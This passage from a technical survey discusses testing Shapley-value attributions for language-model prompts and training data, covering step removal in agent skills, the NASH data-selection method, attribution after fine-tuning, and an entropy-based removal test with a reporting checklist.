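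Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, respond to such critiques by arguing that many failures come from choices that researchers leave unstated, such as what counts as absence. Stating these choices prevents some misreadings, but it would not help with these demonstrations, because a prompt whose demonstrations do nothing would have the same shares under the same choices. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and querying the model directly. This can take thousands of queries for a continuous feature, but to learn what happens without C, the analyst only has to run the prompt without it.

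### Removing steps from an agent's instructions

*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested shares by removing the highest-ranked players. The players are steps in a skill, a file of written instructions that an AI agent follows for one kind of task. The three skills cover filling in offer letters (10 steps), repairing factory schedules (9 steps) and turning dialogue scripts into graphs (11 steps). Exact values therefore required 1,024, 512 and 2,048 versions of the instructions, one for each subset of steps. The value of each version was the proportion of three test cases that the agent solved.

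Success fell faster when the researchers removed steps in order of their Shapley values than when they ordered them by leave-one-out, by the score of each step alone, or at random. The steps with high values usually linked a condition to an action. For example, a step on when the agent should consider a different machine for a delayed job had a share of 0.116, compared with −0.019 for a sentence explaining that Word's spell-check can split up text.

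This test favours Shapley values because it averages success over every version that lacks the removed steps, including versions that lack many others. Removing a single step lowers that average by half of the step's Banzhaf value, which is its average marginal contribution with all coalitions weighted equally. A Shapley value is a similar average, while leave-one-out uses only one coalition. If the test had measured success with the full instructions minus one step, leave-one-out would have done best by construction.

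Liu and colleagues also found many ties among leave-one-out scores. With three test cases, such a score can take only seven values, so ties are likely even between steps that differ in importance. They warn that when steps depend closely on one another, a large share may only mean that the procedure fails without the step.

Exact values are impractical to compute for longer skills, so the paper also proposes a sampling method, BAES. BAES first evaluates the empty and full instructions, each step alone, and each version with one step missing. It then chooses versions that differ by one step from several earlier ones, concentrating on steps and coalition sizes where contributions vary most. In a pilot with ten steps and 99 evaluations, BAES produced 206 usable marginal contributions, compared with 115 distinct ones from permutation sampling. In the main tests, it came closer to the exact values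 than four other estimators when there were few evaluations. Its estimates are biased because it samples some contributions more often than others.

### Selecting training examples

For training data, the corresponding test is to train a model on the examples with the highest shares and compare it with models trained on random subsets of the same size. The random subsets should go through the same screening as the selected examples. Li, Zhao and Huai's baseline did not go through that screening.

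High shares can fail this test even when they are exact. Tian and colleagues give two reasons why this happens when the value function averages accuracy over many questions: a single share doesn't show which questions an example helps with, and adding up shares ignores overlap between examples. Suppose training examples A and B each have a share of 0.5 for question 1 and 0 for question 2, while C has a share of 0 for question 1 and 0.4 for question 2. Their average shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so choosing the top two gives A and B, neither of which helps with question 2.

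Their method, NASH, keeps the shares for each question separate. It adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

−Σ exp(−λ s(q)),

where the sum runs over the questions, s(q) is the total share of the chosen examples for question q, and λ controls how quickly further help with the same question loses value. With λ = 2 in the example above, B would add 0.23 after A, whereas C would add 0.55, so the method chooses A and C. The separate shares require no extra training, because computing average accuracy already involves checking every question.

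In tests with logistic regression and two language models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, NASH produced higher accuracy than ordinary Data Shapley and random selection at every subset size. As in the tests by Wang and colleagues, Data Shapley sometimes did no better than random selection but improved when many labels were wrong, because examples with wrong labels tend to be harmful for every question. NASH still did better than Data Shapley when many labels were wrong.

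NASH would not solve the sufficiency problem for a single test question's coverage. With one question, the formula rises with the total share, so NASH picks the examples with the highest shares, and the developer still has to test them directly.

### What the model already knows

A passage in the prompt can support an answer and still have a small share of the attribution because the model already knew the fact. To study this, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared attributions before and after fine-tuning, using three models and four methods, including *TokenShapley*. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each prompt contained six passages, three from the collection of texts used for fine-tuning and three from other texts.

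The two rankings of the passages scored only 0.34 to 0.56 for agreement, where 1 means identical. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33, so some of the rankings had little in common. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had learned from, but they were right at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues treat the change in ranking as a failure, since the passage supports the answer just as well after fine-tuning. That is right for a user who wants to find supporting evidence. But a user who wants to know what reduces the model's uncertainty should expect a known fact to get a smaller share, because repeating it changes the answers less. A small share therefore doesn't mean that a passage is irrelevant or wrong. Running the question without any passages helps to separate these cases. If the model already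 gives consistent answers, the passages have little uncertainty left to remove.

The same study measures whether the top-ranked passages are sufficient and whether they are necessary. Sufficiency is the fraction of the full context's accuracy gain that remains when the prompt contains only those passages. Necessity is the fraction of that gain lost when they are removed. For Qwen3 32B, the top three passages chosen by a leave-one-out method called TracLLM scored 1.00 for sufficiency but only 0.44 for necessity. The other three passages could evidently replace much of what the top three provided, so a test that only removed the top passages would have understated their value.

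### A removal test for uncertainty

An analyst can adapt these tests to entropy in four steps:

1. Remove the top-ranked unit from the prompt and leave everything else in the same order.
2. Sample new answers to the full and shortened prompts, using the same number for each, and compute both entropies.
3. Repeat this with other units of similar length, chosen at random.
4. Compare the changes in entropy.

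The new samples matter because a unit may have ranked first partly by luck, and reusing the old answers would count that luck again. Using units of similar length controls for the effect of shortening the prompt. If the top unit ranked first for reducing uncertainty, removing it should raise the entropy. The same test works for a unit with a large negative share, except that removing it should lower the entropy.

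Suppose a prompt contains six notes of similar length, and the entropy is 0.50 bits with all of them. Removing the top-ranked note raises it to 1.30 bits. Removing one of the other notes instead gives 0.45, 0.60, 0.55, 0.70 or 0.50 bits, an average of 0.56. If an entropy estimated from R answers has a noise variance of 0.5/R, as in the earlier budget example, the difference between two entropies estimated from 40 answers each has a standard deviation of 0.16 bits. The rise of 0.80 bits is about five times that.

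The result supports the ranking for this prompt only. A random ranking of six notes would put the most influential one first a sixth of the time, so the analyst should repeat the test on more prompts. If the top-ranked note had the largest effect in nine of 20 prompts, random rankings would do at least that well only about 0.3% of the time, since they would average about three.

Redundant units can make a correct attribution fail a test. In another prompt, notes P and Q state the same date. Either one removes 1.0 bit of entropy, and having both removes no more. Note R independently removes 0.4 bits, and note S has no effect. The Shapley values are 0.5 bits each for P and Q, 0.4 for R and 0 for S.

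| Notes removed | Entropy (bits) | Change from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | n/a |
| P | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S | 0.2 | 0 |
| P and Q | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Like leave-one-out, a test that removes one note at a time misses the duplicates and suggests that R matters most. Removing P and Q together raises the entropy by 1.0 bit, compared with an average of 0.24 for the other five pairs. The analyst can test every pair when there are only a few units, but with many it is easier to group units that state the same thing and remove each group together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed.

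An analyst can also find redundancy by keeping only one unit. With P alone, the entropy falls from 1.6 to 0.6 bits, which shows that P is informative by itself. But this test misses units that work only in combination, such as two notes that are both needed to identify a date. Removing either note would raise the entropy, so the analyst should also test removing units.

Neither test can establish that the answers are better, so the analyst should also measure accuracy when correct answers are available.

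### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. For a Shapley attribution of uncertainty, the essential information is:

- the model, its sampling settings, and the exact quantity that the shares divide, with its value for all players and for none;
- the players, and what the analyst did to make one absent;
- the number of coalition evaluations, the number of answers in each, and the margin of error, including whether it covers decoding noise;
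- leave-one-out scores, if anyone may use the shares to decide what to delete;
- the results of removing and keeping the top-ranked units, with new samples and random units for comparison;
- any groups of redundant units, and the model's uncertainty without the context;
- accuracy alongside entropy, where correct answers exist.
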